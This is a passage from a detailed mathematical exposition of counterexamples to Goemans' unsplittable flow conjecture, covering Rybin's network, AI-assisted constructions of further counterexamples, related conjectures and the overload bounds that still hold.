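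The formula comes from looking for the flow with the largest total share. Put D at t₁, S at t₂ and M at t₃. When ρ is more than 1/2, the best amounts are

a = D − S, b = 2S − D, c = M − S,

and all three blocking conditions then hold with equality. The shares add up to

4 − ρ − 1/ρ − S/M.

If this sum is more than 1, we can reduce all three amounts slightly, which makes the blocking conditions strict while the sum stays above 1. Solving sum > 1 for M gives the formula.

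With demands of 15, 10 and 15, the best amounts are 5, 5 and 5, and the shares add up to 7/6. This flow, the altered one from the discussion of the checks, narrowly fails the strict conditions. Rybin's flow sends 4 units instead of 5 to t₂ along the free route, and its shares still add up to 16/15.

The demands in Rybin's counterexample are 15, 15 and 10, so ρ is 2/3 and the bound on the middle demand is (4/9)/(5/9) = 0.8. The middle demand must therefore be more than 0.8 × 15 = 12. The bound is lowest at this ratio (it is about 0.82 for ρ = 0.6 and 0.91 for ρ = 0.9), so in every counterexample on this graph the middle demand is more than four fifths of the largest. The smallest demand is always more than half of the largest.

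### One in 1.2 million

Ge and colleagues use the conditions to estimate how likely a blind search would be to find a counterexample if it already had the right graph. They divide all quantities by the largest demand, so that only proportions count, and let the demands, their assignment to the terminals and the three amounts a, b and c range over all possible values. They set the costs of all but three routes to zero and let those three costs be any non-negative numbers that add up to 1. Counterexamples fill about 8.44·10⁻⁷ of this space, or 1 part in 1.2 million. Ge and colleagues take this as evidence that a brute-force search over the full space is almost impossible.

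The figure is a volume, and its size depends on which quantities one varies. It is small largely because the three prices have to be nearly equal. For Rybin's own flow, a random choice of prices works only about once in 222 tries. Without the factor for prices, the same calculation gives about 1 in 2,500. If the demands are fixed at 15, 10 and 15, the suitable flows form a tetrahedron that fills exactly 1/108 of the space of all flows.

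A sensible search for a counterexample would leave out the costs. For a fixed flow, a computer can use linear programming, a standard method for problems with linear conditions, to decide whether the flow is a weighted average of allowed routings. If it isn't, the calculation also supplies costs that make the flow a counterexample. GPT-5.6 Pro tested its candidates this way. Martens, Salazar and Skutella (2007) had already stated an equivalent version of the conjecture in terms of weighted averages instead of costs.

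A program can also solve for the flow, because all four conditions are linear in a, b and c once the demands are fixed. Somebody who did not know the conditions could solve a linear problem for each possible set of forbidden routings, which is manageable with only eight routings. Then only the demands remain to be tried. If each demand is 1, 2 or 3, there are 27 ways to assign them to the terminals, and one of these, 3, 2 and 3, gives a counterexample, which is Rybin's network with its demands and flow divided by five.

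Even taken at face value, a rate of one success in 1.2 million tries is no obstacle for a computer, which has to compare only eight routings per try. The search was hard because nobody knew which graph to test.

### How many graphs there are

There are 2⁴² possible sets of arcs on seven labelled vertices, about 4.4 trillion. Fixing an order for the vertices and allowing only forward arcs leaves 2²¹, about 2.1 million. Ge and colleagues cite both numbers and conclude that listing the graphs would be impractical without a way to narrow them down.

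Both counts include many copies of the same graph with its vertices renamed. Removing the copies reduces the 4.4 trillion to 882,033,440, according to *Number of unlabeled simple digraphs with n nodes* in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). Most of these contain cycles, which can be ignored for this conjecture. *Number of acyclic digraphs on n unlabeled nodes without isolated nodes* (Howroyd, 2023) gives 237,684 acyclic graphs in which every vertex has at least one arc. The survey *Computer-assisted graph theory* (2025) devotes a section to well-established methods for producing such a list without duplicates.

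A search also has to choose three terminals from the six vertices other than the source. There are at most 20 choices per graph, which makes fewer than five million cases. Giving each terminal a demand of 1, 2 or 3 raises the number to about 128 million. Some of these graphs have up to 4,096 routings, far more than Rybin's, and each case needs many trial flows or a more elaborate calculation. The computation is large but feasible, and it would have included Rybin's graph with the demands 3, 2 and 3.

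Ge and colleagues are therefore right that randomly guessing everything at once would have been hopeless, but their numbers don't show that a well-designed exhaustive search would have been hopeless too. Such a search looks modest only in hindsight, because in 2025 nobody knew whether a counterexample existed, let alone that seven vertices, three terminals and demands up to 3 would be enough. A search that stopped at six vertices could have found nothing and seemed to support the conjecture.

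### Could people have found it?

Ge and colleagues turn their analysis into a method. It starts from an arborescence, adds shortcut arcs so that all paths stay easy to list, and compares the fractional flow with the averages of allowed routings. They suggest that if someone had formulated this method before 2026, a researcher could plausibly have applied it to small trees and found a counterexample fairly quickly.

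They acknowledge that this claim is weakened by how they found their starting tree, which was by taking Rybin's network apart. A researcher without the answer would have had to pick trees blindly, and after a few failures could reasonably have concluded that the conjecture was true and given up. This objection is somewhat weaker because many other small trees also turned out to support counterexamples, so someone who kept searching would have had more than one chance to find one.

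The mathematics is not advanced. The weighted-average form of the conjecture had been in print since 2007, and the proofs about blocked pairs use facts about stable sets that Ge and colleagues trace to a 1975 paper. The counterexample more likely took so long to find because most researchers were trying to prove the conjecture and few were looking for a counterexample. Failed searches are seldom published, though, so there may have been some.

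Small experiments by hand would also have been misleading, because the simplest cases all satisfy the conjecture. If every delivery has size 1 or 2, which is the obvious first choice, Skutella's theorem on demands that divide one another rules out a counterexample on any network. Networks in which only two terminals have a shortcut from the tree can't give a counterexample either. On Rybin's graph, the conjecture first fails when three deliveries of similar but unequal size compete for the same three arcs.

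## Other counterexamples built after July 2026

The four inequalities that determine when Rybin's graph refutes the conjecture have many solutions besides Rybin's own. To find some, Ge and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Pro their analysis of the graph and asked for whole-number counterexamples that were not multiples of the original. After about 25 minutes, the model returned six, along with a method for constructing more, which the researchers had not written down.

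### New numbers on the same graph

The recipe computes the amounts on the free routes directly from the demands:

a = d₁ − d₂, b = 2d₂ − D − 1, c = d₃ − d₂.

With these amounts, each of the three blocking conditions holds by exactly one unit. On (s,u), for example, a + b + D = d₁ + d₂ − 1, which is one less than the combined weight of the two deliveries. The amounts must also be positive, and the three shares must add up to more than 1. Only the three demands are left to search over.

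Take demands of 15, 12 and 16, so that D = 16. The recipe gives a = 3, b = 24 − 16 − 1 = 7 and c = 4, and the shares add up to

3/15 + 7/12 + 4/16 = 31/30.

The backbone arcs carry 26, 14 and 11 units, so their limits are 42, 30 and 27. Two deliveries on free routes would put 43 units on the first arc, 31 on the second or 28 on the third, depending on the pair. An allowed routing therefore sends at most one delivery on a free route.

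The model set the unit costs of the paid routes at 3, 4 and 3. The fractional flow sends 12, 5 and 12 units along them and costs 36 + 20 + 36 = 92. Sending all three deliveries whole by paid routes costs 45 + 48 + 48 = 141. An allowed routing can use at most one free route, which saves at most 48, so it costs at least 93.

Unlike in Rybin's network, the two end terminals have different demands, and the paid routes do not all cost the same. Equal prices would widen the gap. With unit costs of 16, 20 and 15, each paid route would cost 240 for the whole delivery, the flow would cost 472 and the cheapest allowed routing would cost 480.

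| Demands | Amounts on free routes | Unit costs of paid routes | Cost of the flow | Cheapest allowed routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 7, 9 | 2, 4, 2 | 7, 9, 7 | 125 | 126 |
| 10, 7, 10 | 3, 3, 3 | 5, 7, 5 | 98 | 99 |
| 10, 8, 10 | 2, 5, 2 | 4, 5, 4 | 79 | 80 |
| 16, 12, 16 | 4, 7, 4 | 3, 4, 3 | 92 | 96 |
| 15, 12, 16 | 3, 7, 4 | 3, 4, 3 | 92 | 93 |
| 17, 12, 18 | 5, 5, 6 | 2, 3, 2 | 69 | 70 |

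Rybin's amounts of 5, 4 and 5 follow from the same recipe. In fact, no whole-number flow can do better than the recipe for given whole-number demands. It takes the amounts that maximise the total share when the blocking conditions hold with equality, and lowers b by the one unit that makes them strict. If the recipe fails for some demands, every other whole-number flow fails too. Trying all demands up to 8 this way gives nothing, so the first row of the table is the smallest counterexample on this graph in which all demands and amounts are whole numbers. (Rybin's demands can shrink to 3, 2 and 3, but one of the amounts is then 0.8.)

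The gap in the fourth row is 4.3% of the flow's cost, compared with 3.4% for Rybin's network. Larger numbers widen the gap further because one unit then matters less. With demands of 100, 71 and 100 and equal prices for the paid routes, the cheapest allowed routing costs 8.5% more than the flow. The formula for the largest total share implies that the gap on Rybin's graph can approach 9.4% but never reach it.

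### Two free routes among four terminals

Ge and colleagues next asked the model for a counterexample on a "genuinely different topology". After about 75 minutes it returned a valid one with four terminals, demands of 7, 9, 9 and 9, and costs of 125 against 126. Every arc carried flow, and the proof needed all four terminals. But the new graph contained Rybin's graph, which can be recovered by deleting the fourth terminal and merging the two arcs at the vertex left with one arc in and one arc out.

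In a fresh conversation, the researchers therefore ruled out any graph that can be turned into Rybin's by deleting parts and merging arcs in this way. About 50 minutes later they had a network with nine vertices. It is built around a chain of four arcs, s → u → v → w → x, and each of its four terminals again has one route with zero cost and one with positive cost.

| Terminal | Demand | Free route | Amount | Paid route | Amount |
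|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t₁ | 13 | s → u → v → w → t₁ | 3 | s → u → t₁ | 10 |
| t₂ | 12 | s → u → v → t₂ | 11 | s → u → t₂ | 1 |
| t₃ | 10 | s → u → v → w → x → t₃ | 7 | s → t₃ | 3 |
| t₄ | 13 | s → u → v → w → x → t₄ | 2 | s → u → v → t₄ | 11 |

The largest demand is 13, so the limit on each arc is 13 above its load. Three arcs rule out combinations of free routes:

- (u,v) carries 3 + 11 + 7 + 13 = 34 units, with a limit of 47. If t₁, t₂ and t₃ all use their free routes, the load is 48.
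- (v,w) carries 12 units, with a limit of 25. The deliveries to t₁ and t₄ together weigh 26.
- (w,x) carries 9 units, with a limit of 22. The deliveries to t₃ and t₄ together weigh 23.

Any three of the four terminals are either t₁, t₂ and t₃, or they include t₄ together with t₁ or t₃. An allowed routing therefore has at most two free routes and at least two paid ones. Unit costs of 60, 65, 78 and 60 make each paid route cost 780 for the whole delivery, so an allowed routing costs at least 1,560. The fractional flow costs

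10·60 + 1·65 + 3·78 + 11·60 = 1,559.

Only two pairs are blocked here, and t₄ belongs to both, so the blocked pairs do not form a triangle. On Rybin's graph, such a pattern does not give a counterexample. Here one is possible because t₁, t₂ and t₃ also cannot all use their free routes together.

To match the fractional flow over a timetable of 780 days, t₁ needs its free route on 180 days, t₂ on 715, t₃ on 546 and t₄ on 120. On t₄'s 120 days, neither t₁ nor t₃ can use its free route. Their 726 turns must therefore fit into the other 660 days, so they overlap on at least 66. t₂ can't use its free route on any of those days, but the flow allows it only 780 − 715 = 65 days off that route, which is one too few. The total count gives the same result, because the four need 1,561 turns and at most two can have a turn each day, which allows only 1,560.

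When Ge and colleagues repeated the request in another conversation, they got a network with twelve vertices and five terminals. The demands are 20, 20, 20, 24 and 24, and again no allowed routing uses more than two free routes. The shares that the flow sends along free routes add up to 49/24, slightly more than 2. If sending a terminal's whole demand along its paid route costs 120, the flow costs 355 and the cheapest allowed routing costs 360.

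### How new the new graphs are

To see how much their theory had helped, Ge and colleagues ran a control. They gave the model only the problem statement and Rybin's counterexample, with the same ban on graphs that contain Rybin's. This time it returned a near copy that replaced the two arcs from s to t₁ and t₂ with a single arc from s to a new vertex q, followed by arcs from q to t₁ and t₂. The demands, flow, costs and gap between 58 and 60 were the same as Rybin's.

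The near copy technically satisfied the ban, because only two arcs leave its source, compared with three in Rybin's graph, and neither deleting parts nor merging arcs at a pass-through vertex can increase that number. Ge and colleagues still did not count it as new, because contracting the arc from s to q into a single vertex gives exactly Rybin's graph.

The nine-vertex graph fails the same test. The official proof that it is new also relies on only two arcs leaving the source. Deleting t₂ and contracting (s,u) leaves exactly Rybin's graph, with t₁ and t₄ as the end terminals and t₃ in the middle. The contracted arc doesn't affect the conflicts, because t₃ is the only one of these three terminals whose choice of path changes the arc's load. Deliveries of 15, 10 and 15 to t₁, t₃ and t₄, with Rybin's flow and prices, therefore refute the conjecture on this graph too. Keeping only terminals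 t₂, t₃ and t₅ and contracting the first arc of the backbone also reduces the twelve-vertex graph to Rybin's.

So the claim that these graphs are genuinely different is weaker than it looks. But the conflicts on them are new, and the control run produced nothing comparable. Ge and colleagues conclude that without a framework, the model may have difficulty moving beyond a known example. That is plausible, but they report only one control run in detail, compared with two successful runs with the theory. The control prompt also set a 75-minute limit and restricted the model to the attached material.

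### A search over ten thousand starting points

In their broadest experiment, Ge and colleagues no longer required new graphs and asked how many different trees could serve as a starting point. The model had to fix a tree, then add one shortcut arc for each terminal, and only then look for numbers. The trees could have three to five terminals and at most twelve vertices. The fractional flow had to use both routes to every terminal, which ruled out padding with unused parts.

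The model first listed every tree of this kind with every choice of vertices where the shortcuts begin, leaving out duplicates and vertices that served no purpose. This gave 10,045 starting classes. The load limits depend only on which deliveries' choices affect each arc of the tree. Two networks with the same pattern therefore have the same inequalities, and any demands and amounts that work on one also work on the other. The 10,045 classes have only 572 distinct patterns, so testing every class separately would have repeated work.

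For each pattern, the model tried many demands and flows and checked every combination of routes. It found counterexamples for 326 patterns, which cover 2,535 of the starting classes. The run took about 62 minutes.

| Terminals | Starting classes | Classes with a counterexample | Tree shapes among these |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 44 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 782 | 212 | 24 |
| 5 | 9,219 | 2,317 | 67 |
| Total | 10,045 | 2,535 | 94 |

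The last column counts only the distinct trees, regardless of where the shortcuts begin. A separate program then rebuilt all 2,535 networks and checked them using exact fractions. It examined 77,584 unsplittable routings, compared loads with their limits almost 1.2 million times, and found no errors.

The list includes every starting class within the stated limits, but demands and flows can vary continuously, and the model tried only finitely many values. The figures of 2,535 classes and 94 shapes are therefore lower bounds, and the conjecture may also fail on some of the other 7,510 classes. The list leaves out other kinds of networks, such as those in which a terminal has three routes or two shared paths meet again before they reach a terminal.

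All the counterexamples use the same kind of counting argument. In each one, an allowed routing can use at most r free routes, while the shares that the fractional flow sends on free routes add up to more than r. For three terminals r is 1, for four it is 1 or 2, and for five it is 1, 2 or 3. If there are k terminals and every paid route costs 1 for the whole delivery, the flow costs less than k − r and every allowed routing costs at least k − r.

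With three terminals, only one of the five possible patterns gave counterexamples. These counterexamples fall into six classes, one of which is Rybin's network, so all six share its staggered pattern. With four terminals, 19 of 39 patterns gave counterexamples.

### Encoding any set of forbidden combinations

Ge and colleagues started with a tree and took whatever conflicts it produced. In July, Afrasyab had instead started with a list of forbidden combinations and built a network to enforce it. The list can contain any combinations of two or more terminals. A routing is supposed to be possible exactly when no combination on the list has all its terminals on free routes.

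The construction adds an auxiliary terminal, with its own delivery, for each forbidden combination. Every main terminal has a private free route containing one arc, called a checkpoint, for each forbidden combination the terminal belongs to. The only arcs into an auxiliary terminal come from the checkpoints of its combination, so on any path its delivery must cross the checkpoint of at least one member. The construction is therefore safe against the hybrid paths that had ruined GPT-5.6 Pro's early gadgets.

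All demands are 1. The fractional flow sends a quarter of each main delivery along its free route and divides each auxiliary delivery equally among the checkpoints open to it. If a combination has two members, each of its checkpoints carries

1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4,

and the limit is 7/4. Larger combinations give smaller loads. A checkpoint therefore has room for one whole delivery but not for two.

If every member of a forbidden combination takes its free route, all the checkpoints are occupied, and the auxiliary delivery overloads whichever one it crosses. If at least one member pays for another route, its checkpoint is empty and the auxiliary delivery can go through there. The network therefore enforces the list exactly. The network's size grows in proportion to the total length of the list, but some systems of conflicts need an exponentially long list.

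This construction can encode any conflict, but it does not by itself refute the conjecture, because every demand in it is 1 and the conjecture holds when all demands are equal.

### Why the odd cycles fall short

Afrasyab then changed the demands for one family of conflicts. In this family, an odd number of main terminals form a ring, and neighbours cannot both use their free routes. At most k terminals in a ring of 2k + 1 can therefore use their free routes, for example two in a ring of five. A ring of three is the earlier triangle. The main demands are now slightly below 1 and the auxiliary demands stay at 1, so D = 1.

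In the ring of five, each main terminal has a demand of 17/20 and a share of 41/102. The five shares add up to 205/102, just over 2, so the flow uses the free routes more than any allowed routing can. This looks like Rybin's argument with five terminals instead of three.

But the auxiliary deliveries also incur costs. Each main route has two checkpoints joined by a connecting arc. In the fractional flow, an auxiliary delivery incurs a cost either to leave after the first checkpoint or to enter just before the second. It could instead avoid any cost by entering at the start of the free route, crossing the connecting arc and leaving after the second checkpoint. The connecting arc carries 41/120 in the fractional flow, so a whole auxiliary delivery raises its load to 1, an overload of 79/120.

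Goemans' conjecture allows an overload of D = 1, so all five auxiliary deliveries can travel this way. If all the main deliveries incur their costs, the total is 5, less than the flow's cost of about 8.87, so the network satisfies the conjecture. It becomes a counterexample only under a stricter rule that allows an overload of less than 79/120 of D.

Afrasyab confirmed this with a program that checked every routing in exact fractions. The network has 31 vertices, 45 arcs and ten terminals with three paths each, which makes 3¹⁰ = 59,049 routings. When the overload is limited to 7/12 of D, the lowest-cost routing costs 906/102 and the flow costs 905/102. When the limit is raised to 79/120 of D, the routing of cost 5 becomes available.

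By adjusting the demands and shares, Afrasyab can raise the threshold to nearly 3/4 of D for a ring of three, 2/3 for five and 5/8 for seven, and it falls towards 1/2 as the ring grows. Rybin's triangle needs no auxiliary deliveries and works at the full allowance of D. The rings do not strengthen any known bound, because Dinitz and colleagues had shown in 1999 that no allowance below D is always enough, even without costs. Afrasyab presents the rings as a generalisation of the conflict behind Rybin's network and says they are not a stronger refutation. The thresholds apply only to this symmetric family, so a different network with five terminals in a ring of conflicts might still reach D.

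### A counterexample without costs

Rybin's network left open the weaker conjecture of Morell and Skutella, which does not involve costs. It states that some routing keeps the load on every arc within D of the fractional load, above or below. *Weighted Equitability and Matroid-Constrained Discrepancy* (Bérczi, Liu et al., August 2026) disproved that conjecture too.

Their smallest example has 17 terminals and a largest demand of 32. Each of five central deliveries of 32 units can pass through the left or right side of any of four identical gadgets. The flow spreads these deliveries evenly over the eight possible paths, with 20 units on each. Two central deliveries on one path would put 64 units where the flow has 20, so each path can take only one. Since there are five deliveries and only four gadgets, some gadget must have a central delivery on each side.

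Every gadget also has three deliveries of its own, of 32, 22 and 32 units, which can go left or right as well. Suppose that both sides already hold a central delivery and that the delivery of 22 goes left. (The other case is a mirror image.)

- If the delivery of 32 on its right also goes left, an arc with a fractional load of 53 carries 32 + 32 + 22 = 86, which is 33 too many.
- If that delivery goes right, the last one has to go right too. Otherwise an arc with a fractional load of 33 stays empty, which is 33 too few.
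- But with both on the right, an arc with a fractional load of 63 carries 3·32 = 96, again 33 too many.

Every routing therefore differs from the fractional load by at least 33 on some arc, and the conjecture allows only 32. With more gadgets and larger demands, the unavoidable deviation approaches 9/8 of D. The second step has to use the lower bound because the Dinitz-Garg-Goemans theorem guarantees a routing that meets the upper bound.

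Bérczi and colleagues also refute a special case of the same conjecture, about sharing out car journeys. Each journey has a weight and a list of people who could drive it. In this case, the conjecture is that the journeys can be assigned so that, at every point in time, each person's total is within the largest weight of their fair share. Siyue Liu and Victor Reis, two of Bérczi's coauthors, had proposed this special case. The smallest counterexample has 13 people and 24 journeys, each with two possible drivers. The largest weight is 43, but every assignment leaves somebody at least 44 away from their fair share at some point. Angus Muffatti, also with the help of AI, disproved another conjecture by Liu and Reis, for the case where anyone can drive any journey but its weight depends on the driver.

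The team used GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Pro and Opus 5 to look for proofs and counterexamples. According to the paper's acknowledgements, AI found both of its counterexamples, and the team then simplified them and checked the proofs.

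## Which earlier results stand and how much overload is needed

Rybin's network does not contradict any theorem from before July 2026. Each either assumes a condition that the network does not meet or has a weaker conclusion than Goemans' conjecture.

### Just outside the proved cases

The conjecture holds when all demands are equal, and when each demand divides the next larger one. Rybin's counterexample meets neither condition, because its demands are 10, 15 and 15, and 15 is not a multiple of 10.

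The 2007 theorem of Martens, Salazar and Skutella covers every fractional flow, but its routings may change each demand by a factor of up to 2, as long as the average equals the original demand. On Rybin's network, changing one demand is enough. In the 15-day timetable, the delivery to t₂ can weigh 7.5 units on ten days and 15 units on the other five, which still averages 10.

On the ten light days, t₂'s delivery fits on the backbone with either t₁'s or t₃'s. If t₁ and t₂ use their free routes, (s,u) carries 15 + 7.5 + 15 = 37.5 units, and 39 are allowed. If t₂ and t₃ use theirs, (v,w) carries 22.5 units, and 24 are allowed. So t₁ can use its free route on five of these days and t₃ on the other five, while t₂ uses its free route on eight of the ten. On the heavy days, none of the three uses its free route. Over the 15 days, the free route to t₂ then carries 8·7.5 = 60 units, or 4 a day, as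 in the fractional flow, and the average cost is 58. The demands are 15, 7.5 and 15 on the light days and 15, 15 and 15 on the heavy ones, so of any two demands on the same day, one divides the other.

The proof for scheduling networks requires each delivery to cross only one arc that it shares with others. It doesn't apply to Rybin's network, where the free routes to t₂ and t₃ cross three shared arcs. The network also doesn't settle the three-layer case that Cho and Wein studied, because a delivery there crosses only two shared arcs.

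The theorem of Majthoub Almoghrabi and colleagues covers series-parallel networks, which have a single end vertex. Rybin's network has three vertices with no outgoing arc, so it is not series-parallel, and adding arcs cannot make it so. If we ignore the directions of the arcs and replace each terminal and its two arcs with a single line, t₁ becomes a line between s and v, t₂ a line between s and w, and t₃ a line between u and w. These lines and the three backbone arcs connect every pair of the vertices s, u, v and w, forming the graph K₄. Series-parallel networks are built by joining smaller networks end to end or side by side, which never produces a network that contains K₄, even with extra vertices along its lines.

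### Planar networks

K₄ is planar, and so is Rybin's network. Afrasyab confirmed this with the same reduction to K₄ and pointed out that Goemans' conjecture is therefore false even for planar acyclic networks. Rybin had asked only about non-planar networks, so GPT-5.6 Pro's answer refuted more than the prompt required.

Traub and colleagues proved two theorems about planar acyclic networks, and both still hold. The theorem without costs guarantees a routing in which every load is at most D above or below its fractional value. In Rybin's network, D is 15, and if only t₂ uses its free route, no load differs from its fractional value by more than 6 units. The theorem with costs allows differences of up to 2D, which is 30 here, so all three deliveries can take their free routes.

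Their proof achieves the bound of D with costs when each terminal has two paths that each carry half of its demand. This case doesn't cover Rybin's network, where the shares are 1/3, 2/5 and 1/3. An even split could never give a counterexample on Rybin's graph, because the shares of a blocked pair have to add up to less than 1. For other flows, the proof doubles the allowance to 2D. Rybin's network shows that D is not always enough for planar networks, though they may not need as much as 2D.

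### The least overload that keeps the cost down

For Rybin's network, a single extra unit is enough. The table shows the cheapest routing for each overload allowance.

| Allowance | As a multiple of D = 15 | Free routes in the cheapest routing | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| less than 5 | less than 0.33 | no routing possible | – |
| 5 to less than 6 | 0.33 to 0.4 | 0 | 90 |
| 6 to less than 16 | 0.4 to 1.07 | 1 | 60 |
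| 16 to less than 26 | 1.07 to 1.73 | 2 | 30 |
| 26 or more | 1.73 or more | 3 | 0 |

The fractional flow costs 58, so the cost guarantee holds again once the allowance reaches 16, or 16/15 of D. Sending all three deliveries along their free routes requires an allowance of 26, because this puts 40 units on (u,v), where the fractional flow puts 14.

Dinitz and colleagues showed in 1999 that no allowance below D is always enough. In their example, every routing overloads some arc by almost D, whatever the costs are. In Rybin's network, by contrast, one can route all deliveries with an overload of only 5 units, a third of D, at a cost of 90, so larger overloads are necessary only to keep the cost down.

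Other numbers on the same graph require a larger allowance. The example with demands of 9, 7 and 9 from the previous section remains a counterexample until the allowance reaches 10, which is 10/9 of D. Ge and colleagues define allowed routings for any multiple of D, but they work out the exact conditions only for D itself. A short calculation that is not in their paper extends these conditions to other multiples and gives the largest one for which this graph has a counterexample.

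Let the allowance be k·D, with k at least 1. The proof of the four conditions uses only the fact that the allowance is at least as large as every demand, so the conditions remain exact if k·D replaces D. Consider the symmetric case with D = 1, where the end terminals have demand 1 and share r, and the middle terminal has demand β and share q. The conditions are then

- 1 + β > r + βq + k,
- 2 > 2r + βq + k,
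- 2r + q > 1.

A smaller q makes the first two conditions easier to meet, but the last one requires q to be greater than 1 − 2r. Setting q equal to this limit turns the first two conditions into

k < 1 + r·(2β − 1) and k < 2 − β − 2r·(1 − β).

For β between 1/2 and 1, the first of these bounds rises with r and the other falls. They meet at r = 1 − β, where both are equal to

1 + (1 − β)·(2β − 1).

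The product is zero at β = 1/2 and at β = 1, and it is largest halfway between them, at β = 3/4. The bound on k is then

1 + (1/4)·(1/2) = 9/8.

The corresponding demands are 1, 3/4 and 1, with shares of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. These shares sum to exactly 1, so the flow is still an average of allowed routings. Any small increase in q gives a counterexample, but k must then stay slightly below 9/8.

Suppose, for example, that the demands are 100, 75 and 100, and the flow sends 25, 38 and 25 units along the free routes. The backbone arcs then carry 163, 88 and 63 units. Routing two deliveries on their free routes puts 275 units on the first arc, 200 on the second or 175 on the third, depending on the pair, and each of these loads exceeds the flow on that arc by 112. A routing with an overload below 112 can therefore use at most one free route. With unit costs of 3, 4 and 3 on the paid routes, such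 a routing costs at least 600, while the flow costs 598. This network therefore refutes the conjecture for every allowance below 1.12·D.

Unequal end demands do not help. For demands D ≥ M ≥ S with ρ = S/D, the largest total share was 4 − ρ − 1/ρ − S/M. An allowance of k·D changes it to

4 − ρ − k/ρ − S/M,

which is largest when M = D. The total is then more than 1 only if k < 3ρ − 2ρ², and the right-hand side is never more than 9/8. So on Rybin's graph, an allowance of 9/8 of D always preserves the cost, and no smaller multiple does.

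The gap in cost shrinks as the allowance grows. At an allowance of k·D, the cheapest allowed routing can cost up to nearly

2/(2·√(2k) − 1)

times as much as the flow. The excess is about 9.4% for an allowance of D, 5.4% for 1.05·D and 1.7% for 1.1·D, and it disappears at 9/8 of D.

This calculation covers one graph, and other graphs may need an overload of more than 9/8 of D. Afrasyab's rings don't raise the bound, since an overload of less than 3/4 of D is enough for them to stop being counterexamples. For planar acyclic networks, the calculation and the theorem of Traub and colleagues together show that the smallest multiple of D that always preserves the cost is at least 9/8 and at most 2.

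### Where the related conjectures stand

The counterexample also disproves every stronger conjecture that includes Goemans' claim about cost, such as the stronger conjecture of Morell and Skutella. A separate counterexample, the 17-terminal network of Bérczi and colleagues, disproves Morell and Skutella's weaker conjecture, which has the two-sided bounds but no costs.

The 17-terminal network can't be planar, because the theorem of Traub and colleagues would then apply to it. Planarity therefore guarantees the bound of D when there are no costs, but not when there are. In both problems, the known counterexamples come close to 9/8 of D, but the two figures measure different things. In larger versions of the 17-terminal network, with more gadgets and larger demands, every routing deviates by almost 9/8 of D on some arc, above or below, even when costs are ignored.

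The table shows what these results establish about the smallest multiple of D that is always enough. All networks in the table are acyclic.

| What the routing has to satisfy | All networks | Planar | Series-parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound on loads | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Upper and lower bounds | at least 9/8 | 1 | 1 |
| Upper bound, no extra cost | at least 9/8 | 9/8 to 2 | 1 |
| Upper and lower bounds, no extra cost | at least 9/8 | 9/8 to 2 | 1 |

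The last three entries under "All networks" have no upper limit because no one has proved that any fixed multiple of D is enough. Bérczi and colleagues list as an open problem whether 2D is enough for the two-sided bounds without costs.

An answer would also help with costs. Swamy and colleagues applied their method to the weaker conjecture of Morell and Skutella, which is now known to be false, but the method works for any multiple of D. It shows that if the loads can always be kept within C·D of the fractional ones, for some fixed C, then they can also be kept within 2C·D at no extra cost. C must be at least 9/8 for general networks, so the best bound this method could now give is 2.25·D. A positive answer to the question about 2D would give 4D.

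For planar acyclic networks, the premise is a theorem with C = 1, so the method again gives a bound of 2·D with costs. The method's trade-off between cost and overload also holds, so an overload of at most 1.5·D is possible at no more than twice the cost. Swamy and colleagues also applied their method to ring loading, where it turns the known bound of 1.3·D without costs into a bound of 2.6·D with costs. The ring loading result doesn't depend on any conjecture.

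### A bound that depends on the length of paths

On general networks, the overload can be limited at no extra cost if the paths are short. Let ℓ be the largest number of shared arcs on any path that the fractional flow uses. A rounding theorem that Bérczi and colleagues prove for a much wider class of problems implies that some unsplittable routing costs no more than the fractional flow and changes the load on every shared arc by at most 2ℓ·D.

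The proof first divides the flow into paths. Its unknowns are the fractions of each terminal's demand sent along each path. Linear programming finds the cheapest fractions that leave the load on every shared arc unchanged. The solution should be a corner of the set of possible solutions, where the conditions that hold with equality determine all the unknowns. The procedure discards paths with fraction 0 and makes paths with fraction 1 final. It also drops the load condition for any arc that at most 2ℓ undecided paths cross, because later choices can change the load on that arc by at most 2ℓ·D. It then solves the smaller problem and repeats. Dropping conditions cannot raise the minimum cost, so the final routing costs no more than the flow.

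The procedure cannot get stuck. If it did, more than 2ℓ undecided paths would cross each remaining arc. Each path crosses at most ℓ of these arcs, so there would be fewer than half as many arcs as undecided paths. Each undecided terminal has at least two undecided paths, so there would be at most half as many terminals as paths. Each arc and each terminal contributes one condition, so there would be fewer conditions than unknowns, which is impossible at a corner.

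For two-layer scheduling networks, ℓ is 1 and the bound is 2D, twice what the method of Shmoys and Tardos achieves. The bound is 4D for the three-layer networks of Cho and Wein, and 6D for Rybin's graph, where the true value is 9D/8. On networks with long paths, the bound is too loose to be of much use.

### Approximation algorithms

Goemans' conjecture, in its algorithmic form, would have made it simple to plan whole deliveries. A planner could compute the cheapest fractional flow within the capacities, which is easy, and convert it at no extra cost into an unsplittable routing that overloads no arc by more than D. The result would cost no more than the cheapest unsplittable routing within the capacities, because any such routing also counts as a fractional flow within the capacities.

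The counterexample rules out this approach for general networks, but an algorithm with the same guarantee may still exist. If some unsplittable routing respects the capacities, the cheapest such routing has no overload, so a suitable routing exists and the only difficulty is finding one quickly. No single network can show that finding one quickly is impossible. In Rybin's network, with capacities equal to the loads, no unsplittable routing respects the capacities, because the delivery to t₁ is 15 units and the two arcs into t₁ have capacities of 10 and 5.

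Skutella's older bound of 2·x(a) + D at no extra cost also still holds. On Rybin's backbone arcs, it allows 63, 43 and 33 units, enough for all three deliveries to take their free routes. If every capacity is at least D, the bound keeps each load within three times the capacity, while Goemans' conjecture would have kept it within twice the capacity.

No choice of numbers on Rybin's graph can show that a factor of two is impossible in this setting. A counterexample on this graph needs three blocked pairs of deliveries. Twice the capacity is at least 2D, so two deliveries always fit on (u,v) and on (v,w). Only (s,u) can still block a pair, the deliveries to t₁ and t₂, because the delivery to t₃ also crosses (s,u) on either route.

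In scheduling, the two-sided bounds matter more than costs. Because Morell and Skutella's weaker conjecture is false, it cannot provide the factor of three for Rohwedder's problem of minimizing the longest time between a job's release and its completion. Traub and colleagues note that a bound of any fixed multiple of D would still give a solution within a fixed factor if an algorithm can find the routing efficiently. The best method that Bérczi and colleagues cite has a factor proportional to √(log n), where n is the number of jobs.

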